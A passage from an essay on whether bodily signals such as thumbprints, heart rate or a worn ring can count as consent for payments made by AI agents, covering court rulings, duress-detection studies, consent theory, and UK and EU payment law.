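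The court relied on an analogy from Justice John Paul Stevens. The state may force a suspect to hand over the key to a strongbox, but not to reveal the combination of a wall safe, which exists only in the suspect's mind. Payne argued that a thumb unlocks a phone just as a passcode does and deserves the same protection. The judges replied that although both can open the phone, only the passcode requires the suspect to disclose a thought.

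In *United States v. Brown*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found a violation on somewhat different facts (Millett, 2025). FBI agents had arrested Peter Schwartz over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Schwartz offered three passwords, none of which worked, and then unlocked the phone with his thumb. The agent could not remember what they had said to each other. The government first argued that Schwartz had consented, but later conceded that the agent had compelled him.

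Millett held that the touch was testimonial because, by opening the phone when ordered to, Schwartz had in effect said "I know how to open the phone" and "I have control over and access to this phone", and had shown which finger worked. The trial court should therefore have excluded the messages found on the phone. The appeals court sent the case back to determine which convictions the error had affected. Wallentine notes in *Compelling a Thumbprint to Unlock Phone Violated Fifth Amendment* that President Trump later pardoned Schwartz and his co-defendants.

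The split between the two rulings is narrower than the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* suggests when it presents them as opposites. Millett calls the decision consistent with *Payne*, because the officer in *Payne* moved the suspect's thumb, while the officer in the later case gave an order. The Ninth Circuit had warned that the result might have been different if Payne had had to choose the finger.

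Their reasoning still conflicts in places. Millett also argues that opening a phone immediately shows who controls it, without laboratory analysis. That seems equally true when an officer moves the thumb. The Ninth Circuit thought this argument confused whether evidence is incriminating with whether it is testimonial. State courts disagree too. Oregon's supreme court has held that biometric unlocking is testimonial, while Minnesota's supreme court and a California appeals court have held that it isn't. A primer from the NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, calls the case law "mixed" and names *Brown* as the most recent federal appeals ruling.

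Investigators seem to have adapted to *Brown*. In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson while investigating one of her alleged sources. The Intercept's *Washington Post Raid Is a Frightening Reminder* (2026) describes a warrant that let agents hold her phone to her face and press her fingers to it, but did not let them ask which finger unlocked it. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the outlet that *Brown* had probably influenced this limit.

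Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, told FBI agents that she did not use biometrics. They told her to try anyway, and her work laptop unlocked when she put her index finger on it, according to *FBI Couldn’t Get into WaPo Reporter’s iPhone*. The government said in a court filing that investigators "assisted" her, according to CJR's *Was the FBI Raid on a Washington Post Reporter’s Home an Act of Retribution?* (2026). The court fight since then has mostly concerned press freedom. In February a judge barred the Justice Department from searching her devices itself, and the department appealed in March.

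### What a thumbprint expresses

If a thumbprint expresses the contents of a mind, the Fifth Amendment can keep the resulting evidence out of a trial. If it doesn't, the print is like a blood sample, and prosecutors can use what it leads to. In neither case is the print evidence of consent. On the Ninth Circuit's view, Payne's thumbprint communicated nothing from his mind, so it could not have communicated permission. On Millett's view, Schwartz communicated knowledge and control, but he did so under compulsion, so his act was testimony without being voluntary, like a forced confession.

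A fingerprint match may show little even about what a person knows. Natanson's laptop opened when she touched it, but if she really believed that she had no fingerprint set up, she could not have meant by that touch that her finger was the password. A log entry that records only a successful match could result from an owner paying a bill, a suspect obeying an order or an officer moving somebody's hand.

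Both courts discuss the precedent of *Doe v. United States* (1988), in which the government made a man sign a form consenting to the disclosure of any foreign bank accounts he might have. The Supreme Court held that signing it was not testimonial, because the form did not state that any account existed. The government could use the form to seek the records, but the man had not agreed to anything in the ordinary sense. This is close to Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between consent that satisfies an institution's rules and consent that a person has really given.

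A passive wristband doesn't fit easily into either case, since its wearer neither chooses a finger nor has one seized. Using the heartbeat only to identify the wearer would resemble taking a blood sample, but using it to infer willingness would be more like a lie detector test, which the Supreme Court has suggested can be testimonial even when the person can't control the response. Millett explains why, describing a racing heartbeat as the physical form of a thought such as "what I said is false" or "I am scared to say this". The heartbeat alone doesn't show which of these thoughts the person had.

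### Looking for duress in the body

*Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (Gupta and Gao, 2010) describes a system that generates a cryptographic key from the user's voice and skin conductance. Coercion should change the user's emotional state and therefore their skin conductance, so the attacker would not get the correct key. An attacker who knew this would have less reason to threaten the user.

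The researchers tested the idea on 39 people and reported "moderate" rates of false positives and false negatives. They called the study preliminary, and its sample is too small to establish the low error rates that payments need. Experimenters can't ethically make volunteers fear for their lives, so such studies can't test the system under that degree of fear. The system's main strength could also be dangerous, because a victim who wanted to obey might be unable to produce the key, and an attacker who had never heard of the system might take this for defiance.

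A related study, *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting* by Gupta, Ding and Gao, looked at people who help a friend regain access to an account. The helpers' skin conductance fluctuated involuntarily when someone coerced them into assisting an attack. This matters for systems that ask a second person to approve a payment, since an attacker can threaten that person too. Together, the studies suggest that coercion often produces a skin response, but they don't show how often the same response occurs for other reasons.

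A wearable's stress score can rise for many reasons other than duress. Siepe, Fried and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 800 students who wore Garmin watches for about three months and reported how they felt several times a day. The watches' stress scores had almost no relation to the stress the students reported. The scores may still have measured something real, such as physical arousal, which excitement, illness or climbing stairs can also cause. The students were reporting ordinary stress, and being threatened with a knife would presumably produce a stronger response, but a duress detector has to distinguish that response from months of ordinary readings.

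The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion about lie detectors in its 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. A polygraph records breathing, sweating, and heart and blood vessel activity. The review found that deception can change these, but so can other states, including an honest person's anxiety about the test. No known bodily response is unique to lying. The same problem applies to detecting coercion, even with perfect sensors.

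The review also showed that when spies are rare, a polygraph can fail far more innocent people than spies. In its hypothetical example, 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. If the test is set to catch eight of the spies, it also fails 1,598 innocent people.

Pereira's first version of LICET, from June 2026, used the same thresholds for everyone. The server refused a request if the heart rate was above 100 beats a minute and the variation between beats was below 35 milliseconds. A frightened athlete whose pulse had risen from 45 to 95 would have passed, and somebody whose heart normally beats fast might have failed even when relaxed. Pereira acknowledged both kinds of error and called for personal baselines, which the July version introduced.

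### Working through LICET's numbers

A personal baseline is a real improvement, but the recommended limit of 2.5 would refuse a great many calm people. For a single signal, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations would exclude about 1.2 per cent of calm readings. LICET combines five signals, and their deviations add up. If the signals are normally distributed and the server knows the wearer's baseline exactly, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. The share of calm sessions refused is then

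$$P(D_M>2.5)=P(\chi^2_5>6.25)\approx 0.283$$

or about 28 per cent. The average squared distance of a calm session is 5, which corresponds to a distance of about 2.2, so an ordinary calm reading is already close to the limit. An agent that paid five bills a day would have one or two of them refused while its owner was perfectly content. Raising the limit to about 3.9 would cut the refusals to 1 per cent, but it would also let more frightened people through.

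The server's baseline is also only an estimate, based on a minimum of five calm sessions. Pereira's description of a covariance matrix "across sessions" suggests that each session contributes one set of five values. If so, the server can't calculate the distance with only five sessions, because the formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a covariance matrix computed from five points in five dimensions never has one.

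Three points in ordinary space always lie on a flat plane, so they don't show how far readings spread above or below it. Similarly, five sessions leave one direction in which the wearer appears never to vary, and the formula would have to divide by that measured variation, which is zero.

A sixth session makes the inverse possible, but with the standard correction for an estimated baseline (Hotelling's T-squared), the server would refuse about 92 per cent of calm sessions. With 20 sessions it would still refuse 48 per cent. Engineers could cut each three-minute session into shorter pieces to get more data, but pieces from one sitting tend to resemble each other, so they would understate how much the wearer varies from day to day. The baseline also expires after 30 days, so the user would have to repeat the sessions every month.

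How much should anyone read into a refusal? That depends on how common coercion is and how often the system detects it, and nobody has measured either for LICET. Assume that one request in 100,000 is coerced and that the server catches 90 per cent of coerced requests. Using the more favourable refusal rate of 28.3 per cent, 100,000 requests would produce

$$0.9\ \text{coerced refusals}\quad\text{and}\quad 99{,}999\times0.283\approx 28{,}300\ \text{willing refusals}$$

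Only about one refusal in 31,000 would involve a coerced person. With a system that refused just 1 per cent of willing people, the figure would be about one in 1,100, which is still far too low for a bank to call the police after every refusal. A refusal would be stronger evidence of coercion among people at high risk. If one request in 1,000 were coerced, about one refusal in 315 would involve coercion.

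A pass is somewhat more informative. On the same assumptions, 10 per cent of coerced requests pass, compared with 72 per cent of willing ones, so a pass cuts the odds of coercion about sevenfold. This is the best argument for the check, but it depends entirely on the assumed detection rate and on the attacker asking only once. LICET sets no limit on repeated requests. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, but a victim's pulse may well settle over several hours, which would make later attempts more likely to pass.

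### Calm victims and nervous customers

Some coerced people will be calm from the start. A woman whose partner has controlled her money for years may feel nothing unusual when he tells her to send more. A blackmailer can make the threat on Monday and demand payment on Friday, so the victim's fear may have passed before LICET records anything.

Willing people can also be nervous, particularly about the payments that matter most. Someone sending the deposit for a first home may have a racing heart because they want the purchase so much. People with panic disorder could be locked out during an attack, when they might need to pay for a taxi home. The distance increases with departures in either direction, so the server could also refuse somebody for being more relaxed than usual. The server must refuse any request over the limit, and the wearer has no way to confirm that they want to pay.

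A refusal can put a victim in danger. With each refusal, the server sends the agent a reason, such as an "anomaly" in the user's state, and a coercion risk label. If the agent displays this on the phone, a robber holding the phone learns that the victim's body has triggered an alarm. An abusive partner could find out later, since the ledger records the coercion risk and the protocol includes a way to look up past requests. A message such as "service unavailable" would be safer, and the server should send the real reason only to someone the user has chosen in advance.

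### Duress codes, delays and limits

A duress code is a second PIN, or a different finger on a fingerprint reader, that appears to work normally but secretly signals that the user is under threat. Designers have also proposed using small facial movements as the signal. The user sends the signal deliberately, so nobody has to infer what caused a bodily response, as they would with a polygraph. A willing but nervous customer would use the ordinary PIN.

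But a duress code has to work even if the attacker suspects that the victim is using one. Robbers who know about these codes may demand both PINs or have an accomplice check whether the money arrived. The agent might therefore have to send a small real payment and hold back the rest. Terrified victims must also remember a code they have never used. In 2010 the FTC studied emergency PINs and found that no cash machine used them.

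*Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012) describes a login secret that the user cannot reveal. Participants played a computer game that trained them in a pattern without their conscious knowledge. They could later log in by performing the pattern, but could not reconstruct it or even recognise short fragments of it. This would help against an attacker who wants to extract a password and use it elsewhere, but would do little against one who makes the victim log in and hand over the phone.

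Delays and limits don't depend on detecting anything. In 2021, Brazil's central bank responded to the Pix kidnappings by limiting nighttime transfers between individuals to 1,000 reais. It also made banks wait at least 24 hours before raising a customer's limit on request, so that kidnappers could not make a victim raise it immediately. The Manhattan district attorney has asked payment apps for stricter protections, including lower default limits and a wait of up to a day for large transfers, according to DNA Magazine.

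A delay gives a drugged victim time to wake up and cancel. However, it also holds up large payments that honest users need to make urgently, and it might lead a kidnapper to hold a victim for longer. It works only if the victim is away from the attacker before it ends. Apple's Stolen Device Protection makes an iPhone user wait an hour before certain changes, such as setting a new account password, but can skip the wait in familiar places such as the home. It is therefore sensible protection against a thief in a bar but does very little against somebody who lives with the owner.

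| Measure | Drugged victim | Threat from a stranger | Abusive partner at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress detection from the body | May detect some drugs | Many false alarms; a visible refusal is dangerous | Fear may be part of the baseline |
| Covert duress code | No help while incapacitated | Useful if the attacker is fooled | Risky if the partner discovers it |
| Delay | Time to wake and cancel | Useful after release | Little help without outside support |
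| Spending limit | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Partner can repeat the demand |

Limits probably offer the most protection for the least trouble, and they are easy to apply because an agent's mandate can already name payees and amounts. The bill-paying agent could pay the electricity company at once but hold the 4,800 pounds for a day because the account is new. The owner should be able to cancel from any device during that day, and a trusted person outside the household could receive a notice. Raising the limit or removing the delay should also take a day, since otherwise an attacker could just make the owner change the settings first.

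## Implied consent, advance agreement and withdrawal

A dinner guest takes a second potato without asking, and a bank pays the rent each month under a standing order the tenant set up years ago. If consent can hold in these cases without a fresh "yes", perhaps it can also hold when an agent has only a reading from a wristband or a ring. That depends partly on what consent is, which philosophers disagree about.

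### A decision or a message

The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold that consent is a state of mind. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), Hurd describes people changing what others may do "by sheer exercise of will". Hurd thinks consent is an intention that the other person do the act, while Alexander thinks it is a decision to give up any complaint about it. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue that a person can consent without anyone else knowing. If you have decided that your neighbour may borrow your bike, you have already consented. A neighbour who takes it with no reason to think you have consented does only what you have permitted, but is still to blame for risking taking it without your consent.

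In *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, Dougherty (2019) defends the rival view that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must communicate the decision. In one example, two shy people both want to have sex but neither says so, and one goes ahead because he assumes the other would object if she were unwilling. Dougherty holds that she has not consented, because saying nothing is too ambiguous, though he thinks sex against her will would have been a much worse wrong. In *The possibility of consent*, Owens (2011) argues that people have an interest in certain acts wronging them "unless we declare otherwise", which gives a reason to care about the declaration itself.

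If the owner of the wristband is reading a novel and has never heard of the 4,800-pound invoice, there is no consent on either view, because the owner has decided nothing and said nothing. The views differ if the owner saw the invoice at breakfast, privately decided to pay it and then picked up the novel. For Hurd and Alexander, the owner consented at breakfast, and the calm pulse that the agent later reads is at best weak evidence of that decision. For Dougherty, the owner has not consented to a payment of this size, because they have communicated nothing.

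Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, takes an intermediate position. He imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car, and who silently gives up his claim to the money so that his son will not be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, but as defective consent, because the son is not responding to his father's decision. A person who receives defective consent may still owe an apology or an explanation. Like the son, an agent that makes a payment because its owner's pulse is calm is not responding to the owner's decision, even if the owner had already decided to allow the payment.

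Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* probably offers the most promising theory for a designer of passive approval. It argues that a person can consent without intending to. Bolinger starts from the needs of the person who receives consent. A surgeon can't see into a patient's mind, so if consent depended on a hidden intention, the surgeon would risk committing a serious wrong by operating, even with a signed form. Bolinger concludes that sending a recognised signal of consent is enough, as long as the sender doesn't cancel it and the recipient has no good evidence against it.

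Bolinger limits which signals can count as consent. People in the relevant community must know what the signal means, and anyone who doesn't want to consent must be able to avoid it without undue burden. A calm pulse fails both tests because few wearers know it could mean "yes" and none can easily change it. Bolinger adds that a weak signal isn't enough when a stronger one is easy to get and the person giving consent would bear most of the harm from a mistake. Here, the agent could easily ask on the owner's phone, and the owner stands to lose 4,800 pounds.

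Her theory also covers the payment company that receives LICET's "authorized" message and believes it. Good evidence that someone consented can excuse a mistake, but the consent is still missing. In her example, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says that he saw the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never did. The doctor has every reason to operate and is blameless, but the operation still wrongs the patient, who is owed compensation.

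### Bodily response and willingness

Sex researchers have measured how closely a bodily response matches what people say they feel. A meta-analysis of 132 laboratory studies, with 2,505 women and 1,918 men, compared genital response with self-reported arousal. The correlation was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This means that one measure accounts for roughly 44 per cent of the variation in the other for men and 7 per cent for women. The gap between men and women depends partly on method, including how varied the material was and when participants rated their arousal. A later experiment, *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men*, found correlations of 0.57 for men and 0.43 for women.

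These studies compare two measures of arousal, neither of which measures consent. A couple trying to conceive may agree to sex that neither finds exciting, and some people report arousal or even orgasm during sexual assault. A 2004 review quoted by the Brotto Lab, a sexual health research group at the University of British Columbia, estimated that this happens in 4 to 5 per cent of assaults and concluded that arousal does not show that a person consented. The estimate relied heavily on anecdotes and clinical reports. The evidence was still thin in 2024, when *Victim Sexual Arousal During Nonconsensual Sex* screened 13,894 articles and reports and found only eight articles and one book with relevant data. The frequency is therefore unknown, but the 2004 review's conclusion doesn't depend on it.

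A lack of resistance can also be a misleading sign of consent. *Tonic immobility during sexual assault* (Möller, Söndergaard and Helström, 2017) reports on 298 women who had come to a Stockholm emergency clinic within a month of a rape or attempted rape. The women rated statements about reactions such as feeling paralysed, being unable to move though nobody was restraining them, and being unable to scream. By the study's cut-off scores, 70 per cent had experienced significant immobility and 48 per cent extreme immobility. *Neuroscience evidence counters rape myth* (Dhawan and Haggard, 2023) describes a possible mechanism in which fear and threat block the brain circuits that control voluntary action.

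The exact percentages are uncertain because only 317 of the 1,047 eligible women took part, and they recalled their reactions an average of 19 days after the assault. Earlier studies, mostly done much longer after the assault, found significant immobility in 37 to 52 per cent of people. Even the lowest of these figures is far too high for anyone to treat stillness as agreement.

A bodily response can occur in someone who has not agreed to what is happening, and a person who does nothing to stop an act may be unable to stop it. Both conclusions concern what can be inferred from a body, so they apply to watches, rings and any other sensor.

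These numbers can't be applied directly to AI agents. A correlation between genital response and reported arousal doesn't show how well a pulse tracks willingness to pay a bill, and as far as the published research goes, nobody has measured that. The Stockholm study doesn't show that people freeze when an agent asks them to approve a purchase, or that a wristband would mistake a frozen victim for a calm one. In that study, 81 per cent of the women reported significant fear, and many reported trembling, which a stress detector might well pick up. The risk of misreading a frozen person is greater for a system that only checks whether the user has objected.

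### The data-protection standard

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't qualify.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in 2019 to Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery in Germany. Players had to untick a pre-ticked box to stop the company from storing cookies on their devices. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because the company could not tell whether a player had agreed, skipped the text or never noticed the box. A passive wristband reading leaves the same doubt, and is worse because the wearer has no box to untick.

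The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that scrolling or swiping through a web page can never count as consent, because it is hard to distinguish from whatever else the user is doing. It said that waving at a smart camera or turning a phone in a figure of eight can count, if the user has clear information and the movement signifies agreement to a specific request. People scroll to read, whereas someone who traces a figure of eight after being told what it means has no other reason to do it. By this standard, a calm pulse would not count as consent, but squeezing a ring twice to accept a request on the screen could.

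The GDPR governs the use of personal data, so it doesn't settle whether somebody authorized a payment, but it does complicate passive approval. A heartbeat used to identify someone is biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, and a company that relies on consent to process it must get explicit consent. A system designed to work without asking users for approval would therefore often have to ask for their explicit consent before processing their heartbeat data.

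### Agreeing in advance that a ring means yes

The best defence of passive signals also relies on that first "yes". For example, a user might open the agent's settings, read a short explanation and agree that wearing a certain ring will from then on count as approval for payments under 20 pounds. Nobody is pressuring them, and they know that taking the ring off will stop the payments. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, valid consent requires a person to understand that they are consenting, what they are consenting to and how to refuse. The user seems to understand all three when they agree.

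Someone with a severe tremor might save dozens of painful taps a week this way. Refusing in the name of their autonomy would be odd, since they have used that autonomy to decide how they want to be asked. Bolinger's theory also supports the arrangement, because she allows small groups to create private signals. Her example is couples who practise bondage and agree beforehand that "no" and "stop" will not have their usual meaning, and that a separate safe word will withdraw consent. If partners can change the meaning of "stop" by agreement, a user can surely give a meaning to a ring. She also thinks informal signals are easier to justify when mistakes do little harm, which a 20-pound limit helps to ensure.

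The defence shows that consent doesn't need a fresh act each time, but it's less clear how much the defence permits. The first difficulty is scope. "Payments under 20 pounds" limits the size of each payment but not the number. A fraudster could collect the whole £4,800 in 241 payments of no more than £19.99, which would take about four hours at one a minute. The user almost certainly didn't imagine this when they agreed. A daily total and a list of payees, as in a signed mandate, would fix most of the problem.

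Nine months later, the user may be wearing the ring to track their sleep and have forgotten the setting. Bolinger discusses a similar case, in which Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this places a bid. Bolinger thinks the bid stands unless the auctioneer can see that Adele doesn't understand. This is harsh on Adele, but auctions would be unworkable if every bidder could later plead ignorance. The company behind the ring has less excuse than the auctioneer for relying on a user's earlier agreement, because it knows when the user last saw the setting and can easily remind them. It could send a receipt after every payment and let the agreement lapse after a month unless the user renews it.

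If a ring that approves payments also tracks sleep and warns of an irregular heartbeat, the wearer can avoid approving payments only by giving up those functions. Bolinger counts everything a person would have to give up over time to avoid sending a signal, so the more useful the ring is for other purposes, the less suitable it is for signalling consent. A ring used only for payments would be more suitable, though less attractive to buyers.

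A user's circumstances may also change after they agree. If they lose a well-paid job, the agent will keep ordering lunch because the ring's readings haven't changed. A human assistant who heard the news would ask whether to continue. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) proposes agents that follow a person's condition over months and years. It suggests that routine, low-risk and reversible tasks may justify almost complete delegation, while high-stakes decisions may require consent. Ordering lunch is normally a low-risk task, but a series of small purchases can become a high-stakes matter for someone with no income, even if no single purchase looks unusual.

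The wording of the agreement matters too. Hurd's later essay *The Normative Force of Consent* describes some accounts that treat consent as a permission, so that the act no longer wrongs the person in that way, and others that treat it as giving up the chance to complain later about an act that may still be seriously wrong. A user who agrees that "the agent may make payments under 20 pounds while I wear the ring" gives a permission, while one who agrees that "any payment made while I wear the ring is mine" only promises not to complain, and a fraudster's payment would still be just as wrong. Companies have a reason to prefer the second wording because it discourages users from disputing such payments.

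The hardest problem is that the agent chooses what to request. A customer who taps a card in a shop has picked both the item and the moment. With the ring, the condition is met all day, so the agent determines whether any particular payment goes ahead. Ferreira treats whether to act as a separate problem, which an assistant has to resolve before deciding how to act, and says it may do better to ask, wait or hold back. A maker that earned commission from shops would have a reason to let its agent fill the user's allowance with purchases just tolerable enough that the user wouldn't complain.

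People give human buyers this kind of discretion, so it can't by itself invalidate consent. But they usually give the buyer a specific task. The ring agreement would be much stronger if it covered only "payments under 20 pounds needed for errands I have given you". Even then, a user whose agent buys all the right things without ever asking has less of a part in getting them, and that may matter. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* criticises the idea that consent simply opens a gate, because how people control their lives also affects their relationships with others.

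### What the later reading adds

When the agent buys a sandwich at one o'clock, does the ring reading add any consent to the agreement from that evening? Suppose the user had agreed instead to small purchases "whenever it is warmer than 20 degrees". A thermometer reading would then show whether that condition had been met, but the user's consent would come entirely from the earlier agreement.

Most ring readings permit nothing without the user's advance agreement. They help limit the permission that the agreement gives, because the agent may not pay while the ring is in a drawer or on somebody else's finger. This is a reasonable use of a biometric signal, since it makes the agreement safer than one that let the agent spend at any time and doesn't treat a pulse as consent.

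The thermometer comparison is incomplete because people choose to put on a ring but don't control the weather. A user who puts on a payment ring each morning to switch payments on may be renewing their consent each time, much as a shopkeeper invites customers in each day by turning the sign to "open". If so, putting on the ring is an authorization gesture, and the heartbeats it records for the rest of the day show only that it is still being worn. The gesture is much less clear if the user sleeps in the ring or puts it on mainly to count steps.

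The records should distinguish approval given at the time from payment under an earlier agreement. An entry reading "user approved, 13.02" would be false if the user was in a meeting and didn't know that lunch was on its way. An accurate entry would be "Paid under the agreement of 3 March; ring worn", which would also show anyone who questioned the payment which agreement to read. Requiring entries to cite an agreement would also expose any system that didn't have one.

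### Stopping on weaker evidence

Consent usually covers future actions only until the person withdraws it, and the GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Bodily signals are much more useful for withdrawing consent than for giving it, because mistaking a signal for a "stop" often causes only a short delay, while mistaking one for a "yes" may lose the user's money.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two standards can be. Let *L* be the loss from making an unwanted payment, *D* the cost of delaying a wanted one, and *p* the chance that the user doesn't want the payment. Paying has an expected cost of *pL* and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, so the agent should pause when

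$$p>\frac{D}{D+L}$$

If a delay costs £5 and the invoice is for £4,800, the agent should pause whenever the chance that the payment is unwanted is greater than about 1 in 960.

If one in 2,000 payments to a familiar supplier with the usual bank details is unwanted, the agent should pay the supplier's invoice. But it should stop and ask if the user's ring registers a jump in skin conductance just as the user opens the invoice. Even if such a jump is only three times as likely when the user objects as when they don't, it raises the chance that the payment is unwanted to about one in 670.

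Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the user doesn't want to pay the invoice with new bank details. Suppose also, very generously, that a calm reading is three times as likely from a willing user as from an unwilling one. A calm reading then lowers the chance to one in 28, but the expected loss from paying is still about 171 pounds, while a delay costs 5 pounds. A signal strong enough to justify stopping the first payment is therefore far too weak to justify approving this one. An error-related brain signal could justify a pause on the same grounds.

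An agent should be less ready to pause when delay is expensive. If it is buying a 3-pound ticket for the last bus, and missing the bus means a 15-pound taxi, it should pause only if the chance of an unwanted purchase exceeds 83 per cent. A user whose agent stops every time they climb the stairs will also switch the feature off. The user therefore needs a quick way to tell the agent to carry on, preferably one that doesn't depend on the same sensor.

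Taking the ring off is a clearer signal of withdrawal than a change in pulse, but people also take rings off to wash their hands. Ding and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in an older person who misses a dose of medicine and may have forgotten it, been confused, had side effects or refused it. The agent can stop without knowing why the ring came off, but the reason matters when the ring goes back on. Routine payments could resume automatically, but the agent should ask again about anything it was doing when the ring came off, in case that was why the user removed it.

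A user may want to stop the agent but be unable to pull off a ring or speak, so not stopping it doesn't necessarily mean they still agree. People with brain implants can't take the device off. They need another way to stop the agent, such as a gaze command or a trusted person who can stop it for them, and it should work even when the implant's decoder fails.

### Actions that are already under way

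Withdrawing consent can only prevent what has not happened yet. An instant transfer may be impossible to recall, and nobody can take back a message that its recipient has read. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may act faster than a human could review, and that a supervisor may see only the final output of a long chain of steps. A user who needs ten seconds to notice a problem and remove a sensor ring cannot stop a payment that took five. The right to withdraw is therefore useful for irreversible actions only if the agent waits before taking them.

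A withdrawal of consent must also reach every system acting for the user. Ferreira distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. Different parties may hold these two powers. If a company runs the agent on its own servers and the user revokes the mandate, the agent and any others to which it has delegated part of the job may keep working until the company's system receives the revocation.

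Some tasks are dangerous to abandon halfway. If an agent moving its user to an earlier flight has cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one, stopping leaves the user stranded. Similarly, when a patient withdraws consent during an operation under local anaesthetic, the surgeon must give up the rest of the operation but can't leave the wound open.

Agents can avoid much of this by changing the order of their steps. If the airline allows it, the agent should hold a seat on the new flight before cancelling the old one, so that it can stop at any point without leaving the user worse off. It should also leave the irreversible step until last and, just before taking it, check that the user has not withdrawn consent.

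If the steps of a task can't be ordered so that it is safe to stop at any point, the agent may need to take a few more steps after the user says stop. This exception is easy to abuse, because an agent could describe almost any remaining purchase as necessary. The user and the agent should therefore agree on the permitted steps before the task begins, for example "if I stop you after the old ticket is gone, buy the cheapest seat that gets me home that day". Once the ring comes off, the agent should take only the agreed steps.

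## Legal authorization and who bears the loss

A week after the agent pays the 4,800-pound invoice, the owner finds the payment and tells the bank they never agreed to it. The agent's log contains the entry "approved, 10.15" and a matching heartbeat. Whether the owner gets the money back depends on the country, whether they are a consumer or a business, and how the fraudster got the agent to pay.

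### What a European bank has to prove

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it. The payer and the bank agree on the form of consent under Article 64. If the payer did not consent, the bank must normally refund them by the end of the next business day. Britain copied these rules into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU, so they would probably apply to an invoice in pounds.

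When a customer denies authorizing a transaction, the bank has to prove that the payment was "authenticated, accurately recorded, entered in the accounts" and unaffected by a technical fault, according to Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*. Under the same article, the recorded use of a payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment, or that they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A court may find this record persuasive alongside other evidence.

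An owner who was reading a novel when the agent paid an invoice they had never seen has a good case that they did not authorize the payment. The bank's best reply is the agreement the owner accepted when setting up the agent. If that agreement allowed the agent to "pay supplier invoices under 5,000 pounds while I wear the band", the bank can argue that the owner consented at setup, in the agreed form.

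*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, says the hardest disputes arise when an agent stays within a broad permission but does something its user did not reasonably expect, such as paying a genuine invoice twice. Ashfords would look beyond the authentication checks and ask whether the user had really empowered the agent to make the payment. By that test, permission to pay suppliers should not cover paying a fraudster who poses as one, but PSD2 has no rule that settles the point.

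Britain also has a separate refund scheme for people tricked into sending money to fraudsters. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers, very small businesses and charities up to 85,000 pounds for such transfers. An owner who believed the forged invoice and pressed "Pay" would probably be covered. If the agent paid it without the owner seeing it, the bank might argue that the 2017 rules require no refund because the standing agreement authorized the payment, and that the scam scheme doesn't apply because nobody deceived the customer. That result would be perverse, and an ombudsman might well reject it. But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that the refund rules were designed around human behaviour. It also thinks that behavioural biometrics may help detect fraud without solving the problem of consent.

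The British government is consulting on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) opened in July, and Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026) gives 6 October as its closing date.

### Heart rate as proof of identity

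European law accepts a heartbeat for one purpose, identifying the customer who is making a payment. PSD2 requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments, meaning at least two independent factors from different categories: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. In a 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority, which helps set the technical rules, gave examples of the third category that included fingerprints, face geometry, and heart rate or another body movement pattern "identifying that the PSU [payment service user] is the PSU". The opinion does not treat a calm heartbeat as evidence that the customer wants to pay.

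A company could therefore use a wristband's heartbeat check as one factor and possession of a registered phone as the other, if the check is accurate enough. An online payment of this size would normally also require dynamic linking. LICET never shows the payer the amount or the payee, so it would not meet that requirement by itself.

If a bank does not require strong authentication, PSD2 protects the payer from any loss on an unauthorized payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. A bank that accepted passive approval instead, to save its customers a tap, would take on that risk itself. But the protection covers only unauthorized payments, so the bank could still argue that the customer authorized the payment by agreeing to passive approval earlier.

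### What the new EU Regulation changes

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation's measures will apply from 18 to 21 months after publication, so the current rules will probably govern disputes until well into 2028.

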